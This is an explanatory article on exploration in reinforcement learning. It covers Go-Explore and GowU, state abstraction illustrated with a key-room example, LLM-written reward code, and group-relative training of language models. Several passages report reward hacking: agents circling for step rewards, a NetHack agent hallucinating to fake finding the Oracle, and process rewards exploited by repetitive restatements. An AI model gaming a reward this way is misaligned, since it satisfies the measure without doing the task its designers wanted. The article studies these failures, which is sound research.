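Newer methods have surpassed many of these results. *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) describes GowU, which runs groups of simulated copies of the game in parallel. Each copy takes random actions for a few steps. When a copy loses a life, GowU resets it to the state of the copy with the highest score, breaking ties in favor of the largest RND error. If every copy in a group dies, GowU returns the group to earlier saved states.

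GowU uses RND's measure of novelty to decide where to search, but doesn't train a policy to seek novelty. The final policy trains only on the task reward, so the novelty signal can't change which policy is best. When Mhammedi and Cohan stopped using the signal to choose winners, exploration in Montezuma's Revenge failed.

The table compares GowU with three intrinsic-reward methods and a version of Go-Explore that uses no game-specific knowledge. MEME is a successor to Agent57, and BYOL-Hindsight rewards prediction errors in a way designed to ignore randomness. Its scores are approximate.

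| Method | Uses resets | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall | Venture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND (2018) | No | 8,152 | −3 | 1,859 |
| MEME (2022) | No | 9,429 | 7,821 | 2,583 |
| BYOL-Hindsight (2023) | No | 14,517 | 16,211 | 2,328 |
| Go-Explore (2021) | Yes | 43,791 | 6,954 | 2,281 |
| GowU (2026) | Yes | 196,312 | 101,972 | 6,436 |

Intrinsic rewards have improved a lot in Pitfall, where BYOL-Hindsight, without any resets, scored more than twice as much as this version of Go-Explore. GowU's lead is much larger, and it faced sticky actions during exploration as well as testing. Each exploration run took at most 600 million frames, but training the final policy took far more. In Montezuma's Revenge, GowU scored well below Go-Explore with hand-defined cells, and *TopoExplore* (2026) still uses those cells for that game.

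GowU also solved four simulated robotics tasks from camera images, including opening a door and hammering a nail with a robotic hand. The final policies succeeded in 95% to 100% of trials. During exploration on the hand tasks, the researchers added a reward for first touching the relevant object, but they removed it when they trained the policy.

Some of the older problems remain. Mhammedi and Cohan acknowledge that RND can keep treating random observations as new. They also had to block a newly discovered bug in Montezuma's Revenge that the search could exploit. Because GowU still saves lucky progress, the highway problem probably applies to it, even with sticky actions.

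The biggest concern with GowU on deceptive tasks is that it ranks copies by score first. It is designed for tasks where an agent can still make progress from any state that isn't already doomed. If taking an early reward rules out a better one later, GowU may move all its copies to the state with the early reward and abandon the better route. Go-Explore would keep that route in its archive, as long as its cells distinguish the two routes.

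Resets are still impractical for most physical robots, but they are easy for a language model, which can return to an earlier state by restoring the text up to that point. Mhammedi and Cohan note that researchers already steer language models by copying promising partial answers and dropping others, usually choosing between them with a learned reward. They suggest trying a measure of uncertainty instead.

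## Deciding which situations the agent treats as the same

Go-Explore can return to a promising place only if its cells separate that place from others it has reached. Choosing these cells is part of choosing a state representation. The agent uses the representation to choose actions, and the search uses it to measure what is new. These two uses often need different information. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to know where a skull is to jump over it, but the search shouldn't count a skull that has rolled slightly to the left as something new.

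### A room with a key

Suppose an agent starts in one corner of a room of 10 × 10 squares, beside a locked door. A key lies in the opposite corner, 18 steps away. The agent can move in four directions, pick up the key or open the door. Picking up the key earns no reward. Opening the door with the key earns a reward of 10 and ends the run, and the fastest way to do it takes 38 actions. An action that can't succeed changes nothing. The room also has a clock that counts from 0 to 59 and starts again, but it doesn't affect anything else.

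An agent that knows only its position can't solve this task reliably, because the best move from a square depends on whether the agent has the key. It should walk towards the key's corner before picking up the key and away from that corner afterwards.

Position alone lacks the *Markov property*. A state has this property if it is as useful for predicting the future as the agent's whole history of observations and actions. Let f be the rule that turns a history h into a state. Then f is Markov if, for any two histories h and h′ and every action a and observation o,

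f(h) = f(h′) implies P(o | h, a) = P(o | h′, a)

The Markov condition covers only the next observation, but predictions further ahead follow from it. An agent can act optimally using a Markov state alone. In the key room, two histories can both end with the agent beside the door, but the agent can open it only if it has the key.

The complete history is always Markov, but it is useless as a state because it keeps growing and never repeats, so the agent could never apply what it had learned. A common compromise is to remember only the last few observations. But if the agent can't see what it is carrying, it needs a memory of at least 19 actions in this task, because it picks up the key 19 actions before it opens the door.

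If the agent observes the clock, position and key together aren't strictly Markov either, because they don't predict the clock's next reading. But the agent doesn't need that prediction to open the door.

### Five ways to group states

A *state abstraction* is a rule that groups different states and treats each group as one. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, sorted these rules into five types. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a task whose states are Markov.) The strictest type groups two states s₁ and s₂ only if every action a gives the same reward in both and the same chance of moving to each group. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022) defines it,

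R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and Σ T(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ T(s′ | s₂, a)

where T is the probability of moving to s′, and the sum covers all states s′ in a group. The other types preserve less and can therefore form larger groups.

*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) summarises what each type of abstraction guarantees. The table also lists the smallest number of groups each type allows in the key room, which has 12,000 states if the clock is part of the state.

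| What the states in a group share | Groups in the key room | Planning with the groups | Q-learning with the groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transitions | 200 | Optimal | Optimal |
| Action values under every policy (that ignores the clock) | 200 | Optimal | Optimal |
| Optimal action values | 102 | Optimal | Optimal |
| An optimal action and its value | 56 | Optimal | Optimal, but the estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour is fixed |
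| An optimal action | 6 | Can fail | Can fail |

Even the strictest type removes the clock. The type that preserves only the optimal action values also merges squares in the middle of the room that are equally far from the agent's next target, because the same moves help equally in each. The last type needs only six groups, one for each action.

Grouping states that have the same best action can still produce the wrong policy. In the corridor, suppose the left end gives a reward of 5 instead of 1. Going right is still best everywhere, even at position 1, where it returns 5.99. But if a Q-learner treats all eleven positions as one state and explores at random, its estimates settle at about 3.23 for "left" and 3.18 for "right". Five out of six random runs end on the left, and with only one state, the learner can't record that most of its good experiences with "left" came from position 1. With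 the original reward of 1, the same grouping produces the right policy, with estimates of 2.29 for "left" and 2.53 for "right".

Walsh and colleagues give another example, a grid in which the agent can also change a colour or advance a counter. The penalty for changing the colour depends on the colour, while the penalty for advancing the counter is always the same. A representation has to include both position and colour to preserve all the optimal action values, but it needs only position to preserve the best action and its value. The horizontal coordinate alone is enough to identify the best action, but planning with it gives a bad policy.

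To form the larger groups, however, the designer has to know the optimal values, or at least the best actions. Walsh and colleagues therefore propose solving several tasks from the same family and noting which variables mattered in any of them. The agent can then ignore the other variables in a new task, although a small set of solved tasks may miss a variable that matters in the new one.

Exact groupings are also of little use when no two situations are exactly alike, as Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017) point out in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*. They study groups of nearly equivalent states. But small differences can add up over a long run. If a grouping misjudges every reward by 0.01 in the same direction, the error in the return approaches 0.01/(1 − γ), which is 0.2 when γ is 0.95.

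### What an archive needs to separate

These guarantees apply to choosing actions, and a grouping good enough for that may be useless for exploration. Suppose Go-Explore searches the key room, taking ten random actions each time it returns to a cell.

**Position only (100 cells).** The agent needs at least 18 steps to reach the key and one more to pick it up. Its score is zero with or without the key, so the archive keeps the shorter route, which ends without it. The same happens on every other square, because going by way of the key always takes longer. The archive may briefly store a route that includes the key if that route reaches a square first, but a shorter one soon replaces it. Carrying the key back to the door in one go takes 18 moves and the agent has only ten, so the door almost certainly stays shut.

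**Position and key (200 cells).** Each square now has a separate cell for when the agent has the key. The search can therefore progress from the key back to the door a few steps at a time, as it did on the way to the key.

**Position, key and clock (12,000 cells).** The search still tracks whether the agent has the key, but it treats the same square at a different time as a new cell, so an agent that stands still for 59 steps discovers 59 cells. If the search has to explore from each cell ten times, it needs 120,000 attempts, compared with 2,000 without the clock. Favouring rarely visited cells doesn't help, because it sends the agent back to familiar squares at new times.

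Grouping squares only by their best action gives 6 cells. The archive may then keep just one state, the start, for all the squares where "up" is a best move. To reach another cell from there, the agent has to move up nine times in ten random actions, and the chance of that is less than one in a million.

A designer can avoid this conflict by giving the agent and the archive separate representations. The archive can leave out a clock or an enemy that the agent needs to see. Ecoffet and colleagues argue that the features an archive needs are often easier to identify than those the agent needs to act well. A robot that has to pick up an object should clearly try many gripper positions, and engineers can usually measure those. But the robot also has to recognise the object in many conditions, which may require a trained vision system.

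### Go-Explore's two kinds of cell

In 2019, Ecoffet and colleagues compared two ways of defining cells. The first, which required no knowledge of the game, converted each screen to greyscale, shrank it to 11 × 8 pixels, reduced the brightness to eight levels, and grouped screens that then looked identical into one cell. The second used the player's approximate position, the room, the level, and the rooms where the player had found the keys it was carrying. For Pitfall, the position and room were enough. Simple hand-written programs extracted all of this information from the screen.

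The table gives the average scores of the final policies. The 2021 version adjusted the size and brightness levels of the shrunken screens automatically.

| Game and year | Shrunken screens | Position and other game features |
|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2019 | 43,763 | 666,474 |
| Montezuma's Revenge, 2021 | 43,791 | Over 1.7 million |
| Pitfall, 2019 | No reward found | 59,494 |
| Pitfall, 2021 | 6,954 | 102,571 |

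The scores in Montezuma's Revenge exaggerate the difference in exploration because levels after the third are nearly identical, so a policy that can finish the third may go on to finish dozens more. The number of rooms found is a better measure. In the 2019 experiments, the search with shrunken screens found an average of 35 rooms, compared with 238 for the search with game features. In the runs where it finished the first level, the search with shrunken screens took about 640 million frames to do so, compared with 58 million for the search with game features.

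The version with game features also used those features to choose where to explore next, so the cells weren't the only difference. It preferred the highest level reached so far, places at the edge of the explored area, and states where the player had more keys. But when Ecoffet and colleagues went back to the general selection rule in 2021 and kept the game-feature cells, the search still reached the end of the third level. In Pitfall, they found no special selection rule that helped much, so that comparison better isolates the effect of the cells.

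In Pitfall, the archive had information that the policy lacked. Many of the game's rooms look almost identical but call for different actions. The 2019 archive recorded the room number, which kept these rooms apart, and its best runs collected about 70,000 points. But the final neural network received only the screen image, and training it on the full-length runs failed. The network had some memory, but training often started in the middle of a run, without the earlier part. Ecoffet and colleagues suspect that this made it hard for the network to learn which room it was in. Training on shorter runs worked, and the resulting policies outscored those runs.

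### Good features are not enough

Game features alone can't explain Go-Explore's lead in Montezuma's Revenge, because the agent that combined them with a count bonus scored only 12,240. In *Memory Based Trajectory-conditioned Policies for Learning from Sparse Rewards*, Guo, Choi and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to follow stored routes to rarely visited clusters of similar states and then explore from there. Their method significantly outperformed a count bonus without needing resets.

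Good features help even when the agent has an exploration bonus. In *Contingency-Aware Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), an agent that learned to locate itself on the screen scored 11,618 with a bonus, while PPO without the bonus scored close to zero. The learned position was thus nearly as useful as the hand-made features, although the two experiments weren't designed to be compared.

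Adding information can make a bonus worse. In *#Exploration*, Tang, Houthooft and colleagues (2016) rewarded an agent in Montezuma's Revenge for reaching unfamiliar combinations of position, room and a few other facts, such as whether the laser beams were on. They then tried adding the positions of enemies in the first two rooms.

| What the count included | Average score |
|---|---|
| Position, room and other selected facts | 5,661 |
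| The same facts and enemy positions | 1,672 |
| The same facts and random numbers in place of enemy positions | 3,112 |

When the count included enemy positions, the agent could earn bonuses by staying at a safe distance while the enemies moved, instead of looking for new rooms. Including random numbers in the count did less harm, perhaps because they made every place seem equally new, so the agent had no reason to stay in any one place. The agent still needs to dodge the enemies, so the policy should receive their positions even if the count leaves them out.

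### Adjusting the cells automatically

The best way to shrink a screen depends on the game and on how far the search has progressed. In 2021, Ecoffet and colleagues had the program choose the width, height and number of brightness levels. It treats all screens as a single cell for the first 40,000 frames and collects a sample of the screens it sees, which can grow to 10,000. It then tries 3,000 combinations of settings and keeps the one with the highest H/L.

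H measures how evenly the sample is spread over the n cells that the settings produce:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n

Here pᵢ is the share of screens in cell i. If four cells each contain a quarter of the screens, H is 1. If one contains 97% and the others 1% each, H is 0.12. L is a penalty that grows as the number of cells moves away from a target of 12.5% of the sample size, or 1,250 cells for a full sample.

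The program repeats this adjustment every 40 million frames, or sooner if the archive exceeds 50,000 cells, and sorts the old entries into the new cells. In these experiments, the adjustments took about a quarter of the computing time for exploration.

This prevents the program from putting nearly everything in one cell or giving every screen its own. But H and L don't depend on which differences matter for the task. In the key room, dividing the agent's experience by the clock splits it evenly, which gives an H of 1. If the agent holds the key 1% of the time, dividing it into "key" and "no key" gives an H of only 0.08.

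### Learning what to separate

Designers can also train a neural network to turn each observation into a shorter list of numbers, called a *latent representation*, in which similar situations are close together. DROGO trains a network on a task's layout to obtain a potential, and such a network can also replace an archive's cells.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa (2022), in *Cell-Free Latent Go-Explore*, do this with an algorithm called LGE. It estimates how crowded each visited state's neighbourhood is and sorts the states from the most isolated to the most crowded. The chance of returning to the state with rank R is

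P(R) = (1 − p)^(R−1) p

With p = 0.05, the value used in a maze, about half of the choices come from the 14 most isolated states. The agent then learns to reach the chosen state by following an earlier route, skipping intermediate points that are close together in the latent representation.

The choice of training task affects what the network keeps. Gallouédec and Dellandréa tried three:

- **Predict the action.** The network sees the situations before and after a step and works out which action the agent took. This favours features that the agent can control.
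- **Predict the next state.** The network sees the current situation and the action, and predicts what comes next.
- **Reconstruct the image.** The network compresses a screen and tries to restore it from the compressed version.

In the key room, a network that predicts actions could leave out the clock, which advances whatever the agent does. But it could easily leave out the key as well, because information about the key helps it predict only the pick-up action, which has an effect at most once per run. A network that predicts everything about the next state would have to include the clock. One that reconstructs images may leave out the key because it covers only a few pixels.

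LGE covered almost the whole maze in 100,000 steps. It also explored far more than Go-Explore in a task with a simulated robot arm, where Go-Explore did only slightly better than random actions and never learned to grasp the object. Ecoffet and colleagues had much better results with a robot arm, but they had designed the cells by hand to record details such as whether the gripper was holding the object. Gallouédec and Dellandréa instead used a plain grid of gripper and object positions.

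On Atari, LGE did only slightly better than a version of Go-Explore with shrunken screens and no resets, and both found far fewer cells than Go-Explore with game features and resets. Gallouédec and Dellandréa also picked the training task that worked best in each environment: predicting the next state in the maze, predicting the action for the robot, and reconstructing the image on Atari. A designer working with a new environment would have to repeat that search.

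LGE also doesn't favor the shortest route, as Go-Explore does. In Montezuma's Revenge, the quickest way to the bottom of one ladder is a jump that kills the player. If the run ends when the player dies, an archive that treats the dying player and the safe one as the same will keep the fatal jump over the longer safe route.

Another approach is to learn how much time separates two observations. *Time-Myopic Go-Explore* (2023) adds an observation to the archive only if a network predicts that it is far enough in time from those already there. This could help in the key room, where the agent needs at least 37 actions to fetch the key and return to its starting square. However, it could also treat waiting as progress, because the clock changes while the agent stands still. In Montezuma's Revenge, the archive contained several observations of the player in the same position with the key, but with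 the skull in different places. None were near-duplicates, but whether the skull's position deserves separate entries depends on what the player has to do next.

*Exploration Based Language Learning for Text-Based Games* (2020) builds each cell from the sum of the vectors for the words in the current description, together with the score so far. The score can separate two situations with the same description if the player has earned points between them. It wouldn't separate them in the key room, because picking up the key earns no points.

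### Can one representation serve every reward?

*Forward-backward representation learning*, or FB, is designed to learn a representation once and reuse it for any task in the same environment. It trains two networks on recorded behaviour without rewards. One network, F, describes where a policy is likely to lead from the current state and action. The other, B, describes the states and actions the policy may reach. When the designer supplies a reward function, the method combines it with B to get a list of numbers, z, without training either network further. It then chooses the action for which F and z give the highest estimated return.

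*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proved that this can't be exact for every reward unless the representation has at least as many dimensions as there are combinations of state and action. This is because a designer could reward any single combination, so the representation has to predict visits to each one separately. The key room would need 200 × 6 = 1,200 dimensions, or 72,000 with the clock. A task with continuous positions would need infinitely many. For any smaller representation learned this way, some rewards lead to arbitrarily large errors in the estimated values.

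They also identified a training problem in the original method, where the representation and the policy depend on each other, so both keep changing. Their version, one-step FB, learns the representation for the fixed policy that collected the data and then improves on that policy once. In a small test, its errors were 100,000 times smaller than the original's. Across ten simulated control tasks, it performed 24% better on average without further training. Keeping the policy fixed while learning the representation makes training more stable, but a small representation is still limited in what it can express.

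Which situations the agent should treat as the same depends on the reward. Suppose the key room is changed so that opening the door gives a reward only when the clock shows 30. An agent that takes the fastest route returns to the door with the key when the clock shows 37, and must then wait 53 steps. The archive with 200 cells would keep only this fastest arrival, and ten actions wouldn't be enough to reach the right time. The grouping must now separate situations by clock time, at least for the squares near the door, even though doing so wasted search before.

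### Testing whether a grouping is too coarse

The most direct way to test a grouping is to take the same action in two recorded situations from the same cell and compare the results. In the key room with position-only cells, opening the door earns a reward of 10 in one situation and nothing in the other. If the task has randomness, the designer has to repeat the actions many times to tell a real difference from chance. Jiang, Kulesza and Singh, in *Abstraction Selection in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use statistical tests to choose how detailed a grouping should be when data is limited.

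A designer using an archive can also test its cells with the reference trajectory. At each step, the designer replaces the agent's state with the one the archive has stored for that cell and checks whether the rest of the trajectory still works. Position-only cells fail this test as soon as the agent picks up the key, because in the stored state the agent doesn't have it.

Gallouédec and Dellandréa show that overly large cells can leave parts of a maze unexplored. Go-Explore had visited some cells so often that it stopped choosing them before it found the way into the next one. With small cells, it had to visit many more cells but would probably have covered the whole maze eventually.

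### Testing whether a grouping is too fine

A designer can have the agent wait, or repeat a harmless movement, and count how many new cells it finds. It should find almost none, but in the key room the clock produces 59. Another sign of trouble is a cell count that keeps rising while the agent reaches no new rooms and earns no new rewards. To find the variable responsible, the designer can remove each variable in turn or replace it with random numbers, as Tang and colleagues did with the enemies.

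Trying several levels of detail also helps. Tang and colleagues turned each screen into a code of k yes-or-no values, with a larger k separating more screens, and gave the agent a bonus for unfamiliar codes.

| Values in the code | Frostbite score | Venture score |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3,326 | 0 |
| 64 | 4,029 | 218 |
| 128 | 3,932 | 142 |
| 256 | 4,683 | 263 |
| 512 | 1,117 | 306 |

In Frostbite, the longest code picked up trivial details, so almost every screen earned a large bonus. The agent did worse than one without a bonus, which scored 2,869. In Venture, however, the longest code worked best. Longer codes produce finer groups, which have lower counts and therefore higher bonuses, so Tang and colleagues reduced the weight of the bonus as they lengthened the code. Without this correction, a designer couldn't tell whether a lower score came from the grouping or from the size of the bonus.

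Sometimes no level of detail works because the grouping uses the wrong information. With eight brightness levels, Ecoffet and colleagues' search in Pitfall found 22 rooms and then stalled, partly because it treated rooms that looked alike as the same. With sixteen levels, it found up to 30 rooms before it ran out of memory. When the search grouped situations by position and room number instead, it reached all 255 rooms.

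## Rewards written by language models and rewards for training them

Since 2023, researchers have used language models to write reward functions as code, and sometimes state representations too. Companies also train language models with reinforcement learning to solve mathematics problems, write software and use tools. Sparse and misleading rewards cause problems both when a language model writes the reward and when it is the agent being trained.

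### A search over reward code

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, automated the trial and error that most designers do themselves. Their system gives GPT-4 a short description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward. It then repeats four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions, each as a short program.
2. An agent trains on each one with PPO.
3. The system scores each trained agent on the task itself, for example by whether a pair of robot hands has turned a cup around.
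4. GPT-4 receives the best reward function, its score, and a record of how each part of the reward changed during training. It uses these to write the next 16.

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five searches of five rounds each, which took up to 400 training runs in total. Each search follows the outer loop of Singh and colleagues' optimal reward framework, except that a language model proposes the candidate rewards.

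The record in step 4 helps because a score alone doesn't show what went wrong. For instance, if one part of the reward stays flat throughout training, the agent probably isn't learning from it. When Ma and colleagues gave GPT-4 only the task score, the average result on one group of tasks fell by 28.6%.

Eureka's rewards did better than ones written by researchers on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average normalised improvement of 52%. Eureka also beat L2R, an earlier system in which a language model fills in a reward template. The PPO settings suited the human rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka chose its rewards from hundreds of candidates using the same score that decided the comparison. Rewards chosen this way may work well only with the learner used to test them, as Booth and colleagues found with human designers.

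*Text2Reward* (2023) describes a similar system that can also revise its code in response to human comments. Its rewards matched or beat expert-written ones on 13 of 17 robot manipulation tasks.

### Deciding which candidates to train

Eureka trains a policy for equally long on every candidate reward function, however poor. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) treats the choice of which candidate to train as a multi-armed bandit problem. It keeps a separate policy for each reward function and trains one at a time, in sessions a hundredth as long as a normal training run. After each session, it checks the policy's score on the task and decides which candidate to train next.

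On six simulated control tasks, with total training limited to the equivalent of 15 full runs, ORSO scored 56% higher than a method that trained each candidate reward function to the end. On one GPU, ORSO matched the performance of human-written rewards about as fast as the other method did on eight.

Choosing between rewards can itself be deceptive, because the reward that gives the best results early in training may level off while another overtakes it. A program that always continues with the current leader can then make the same mistake as the greedy Q-learner in the corridor. With 48 or 96 candidate rewards for a four-legged robot, the greedier selection rules did no better on average than the human reward, while ORSO's preferred rule kept finding a good one. That rule has a mathematical guarantee, but Zhang and colleagues' version of the guarantee assumes that the best candidate's total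 score is never behind any other's, so it doesn't cover a reward that starts badly and overtakes the others later.

### Debugging a written reward

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied what goes wrong with rewards of this kind. They had Claude Haiku 4.5 write rewards for 13 tasks, most of them small grid worlds. In one condition the model wrote the reward once, and in another it could revise it up to three times, each time after a short training run. The table shows success rates for five of the grid tasks, averaged over ten runs.

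| Task | Task reward only | Written once | Revised | Written by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey 8×8 (key, door, goal) | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 15.8% | 24.3% | 18.9% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |

One reward for DoorKey gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. Like the bicycle that rode around its starting point, the agent walked in circles to collect this reward, and it reached the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues' system checks for this combination of high average reward and low success rate, and warns the language model about it before the next revision.

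The warnings can also do harm. Tasks where a robot just has to run have no moment of success, so the system warned of "reward hacking" every time, and the language model removed useful parts of the reward. In a small test on KeyCorridor with three runs per version, switching off this warning raised the success rate from 71% to 100%.

More training doesn't explain the improvement on DoorKey, because an agent without added rewards succeeded only 4.7% of the time with the same total number of attempts. But much of the benefit seems to come from better instructions rather than from revision. When Wang and colleagues told the model about common mistakes from the start and described the simulator fully, its first rewards improved a lot. Those written by Claude Opus 5 led to success rates of 91.1% on DoorKey and 84.2% on KeyCorridor. Revision raised both rates to 99.9%, but across three models and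 two tasks, none of the six differences between first and revised rewards remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Wang and colleagues trained agents on five written rewards for DoorKey, with five random seeds each, and estimated that the reward, rather than the seed, accounted for 96% of the variation in success. A designer who uses a language model should therefore ask for several rewards and test each one briefly. Picking the best of three this way, without revising any of them, gave a 92.3% success rate on DoorKey.

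Other work from 2026 tries to make the search more efficient or more orderly. *MLREF* (2026) keeps a collection of reusable reward components, which the language model revises using training results. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) criticises Eureka and Text2Reward for treating a task as a whole, and instead splits it into short subtasks with their own rewards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes CARD, which refines the code without training a new agent in every round. In *WATERFALL* (2026), a second language model reviews the code before training. It checks, for example, that the code leaves the task's states and actions unchanged, but a reward that passes this review can still lead the agent to walk in circles.

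### Writing the observations as well

A good reward doesn't help an agent whose observations leave out information it needs. Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra (2026), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write both the reward and the program that turns the simulator's state into the agent's observations. Their system, LIMEN, keeps the results in a MAP-Elites archive, sorted by the number of observed features and the complexity of the reward code. Each search tried 30 candidates.

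LIMEN's best designs succeeded 99% of the time on an easy and a medium grid task and 85% on a hard one. They succeeded 45% of the time on a task where a robot arm follows a moving target and 48% on one where a four-legged robot recovers from pushes. When the search could change only the reward, success fell to 19% on the medium grid task and 1% on the hard one, though a later passage in the paper gives 2% and 4%. The default observations in these grid tasks show the squares near the agent but not how objects relate to one another, such as which direction one lies from another. When the search could change only the observations, the robot arm never succeeded.

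Searching for the reward and the observations together isn't always best. When only the reward was changed, the robot arm succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 45% for the joint search. Jaswal and colleagues suspect that the joint search produced unnecessarily complicated observations. The 85% on the hard grid also comes from one of the luckier searches. Of five run with different random seeds, three never got above 10%.

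### Have these rewards been tested on deceptive tasks?

None of these experiments was designed to test rewards that mislead exploration. Ma and colleagues chose robot tasks that require skilled movement, and Wang and colleagues describe their grid tasks as having sparse rewards.

A simple measure of progress would still be misleading in some of the tasks, such as DoorKey, where the agent may have to walk away from the goal to fetch the key. A language model can reward picking up the key before any agent has discovered that this is useful, because its training text describes what keys are for. The approach should therefore work best when the stepping stones are common knowledge. A task like breeding the Skull on Picbreeder would be a harder test, because its stepping stones weren't common knowledge.

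The results are less encouraging in FourRooms, where the agent has to find its way through gaps in walls. Every added reward in Wang and colleagues' comparison, whether a person or a model wrote it, did worse there than the task reward alone. *EvoNav* (2026), which evolves rewards for robot navigation, starts its search from a template that penalizes distance to the goal, the same kind of proxy that traps the refrigerator robot behind a wall. The search can remove this penalty only if it finds a reward that does better without it.

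The outer search can also face a sparse reward. If agents trained on all 16 candidates fail, the candidates tie at zero and the score doesn't show which one came closest. The model may find some clues in the training record, but the three failed searches on Jaswal and colleagues' hard grid suggest that these aren't always enough. All these systems need a reliable measure of success to select candidates, and Zhang and colleagues point out that such a measure is hard to write for a goal like walking with a "nice" gait.

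### Language models as judges of what to explore

A language model can also guide exploration directly, without writing a reward function. OMNI (2023) uses one to help choose which tasks an agent should practise. An agent that practises whatever it is getting better at can spend its time on endless trivial variations of the same task, so OMNI considers both the agent's progress and the language model's judgement of which remaining tasks people would find interesting, given what the agent can already do.

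Intelligent Go-Explore (2024) keeps Go-Explore's archive of places to return to but replaces the hand-written rules with a language model. The model chooses which saved state to return to, which actions to try there, and whether a new state is interesting enough to keep. In the key room, the model would probably keep the first state in which the agent holds the key, even though picking it up earns no reward. It would probably also ignore the clock. A designer could then avoid working out in advance which features the cells must include.

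This judgement depends on what people have written about similar situations, so it is least reliable where the route to the goal is surprising. If the goal were a picture of a skull, a model choosing the most promising image might well discard the dish. An agent trained on the model's judgements can also learn to exploit their errors, just as image evolution exploited the errors of an image classifier.

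A different danger appeared in the dungeon game NetHack. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes how Klissarov and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model to imitate a language model's judgments of what looks like progress in the game, then trained agents on that reward. In one task, the agent had to find a character called the Oracle deep in the dungeon. Instead, it learned to make its character hallucinate, which changes how creatures appear, and collected the reward when another creature looked like the Oracle.

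The task's check for success had a flaw that nobody had known about, so the language model's judgement was not necessarily wrong. Klissarov and colleagues suspect that the model's guidance led the agent to explore more deeply and reach rarer parts of the game. An agent that explores better can find flaws in the task reward as well as good solutions.

### Rewarding a language model's answers

When a language model is itself the agent, the state is the prompt and the text written so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word). Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* that the model's own choices are the only source of randomness in this process.

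The simplest reward is an *outcome reward*. A program gives 1 if the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct, or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Researchers call training with such rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The reward comes only at the end, and the discount factor γ is nearly always 1, so the length of an answer doesn't affect its return. With γ at 0.999, a correct answer of 1,000 tokens would have a return of 0.37 at its first token, which would push the model towards shorter answers.

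Many systems use *group-relative* training. The model answers the same problem several times, and the algorithm compares the answers with one another. If answer i receives reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. If all eight are wrong or all are right, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

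Hard problems therefore waste most of the training effort. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, the chance that all eight attempts fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%.

| Chance of solving the problem | All eight fail | All eight succeed | Group teaches something |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.2% | 0% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 92.3% | 0% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 43.0% | 0% | 57.0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99.2% |
| 99% | 0% | 92.3% | 7.7% |

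Making more attempts at each problem helps only slowly. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, 53% of groups of 64 attempts still contain no success. The model learns most from problems it already solves about half the time.

The model learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers because the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward. If the algorithm skipped this step and gave each wrong answer a reward of −1, training would make all eight less likely and leave more probability for other answers. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and it became able to solve more of the problems in difficult tests.

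### Rewarding each step

A *process reward* scores the steps of an answer as well as its result. A separate model, called a process reward model, usually gives the scores. People can label its training data by marking each step as right or wrong. A cheaper way to label a step is to stop after it, let the language model finish the answer several times, and count how often it succeeds. Zhang and colleagues, whose work Yang and colleagues review, found that these labels were often worse than human ones.

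The success rate after a step estimates the state's value, so it can serve as a potential. Suppose the model's chance of solving a problem is 0.2 at the start, 0.5 after the first step, 0.4 after the second and 0.9 after the third. If the reward for each step is the success rate after it, these three steps get a total of 1.8. The model can then get another 0.9 by restating what it has just written, because that leaves its chance of success unchanged, so long, repetitive answers would get the most reward.

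Rewarding the change in the score avoids this. The three steps then earn 0.3, −0.1 and 0.5, and a restatement earns nothing. If the finished answer has a potential of zero, the step that finishes it earns −0.9, and the shaping rewards sum to −0.2 whatever the model writes. This is potential-based shaping with γ = 1, so it can't change which answers are best.

The shaping may also have no effect. Every answer to a problem starts from the same potential, so the shaping lowers every total in the group by 0.2, and subtracting the group's mean cancels the change. The shaping can help only if the algorithm gives credit to each step separately. The model can then learn from a failed answer which steps reduced the chance of success. But estimating that chance requires some successful completions. If only 1% succeed, a few samples will usually give an estimate of zero both before and after a step.

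Yang and colleagues describe another remedy, from Cheng and colleagues, who found that adding up the step scores was a main reason models exploited process rewards. They replaced the sum with the minimum, so an answer's score is that of its weakest remaining step. In the example, a restatement leaves the minimum at 0.4 and earns nothing extra.

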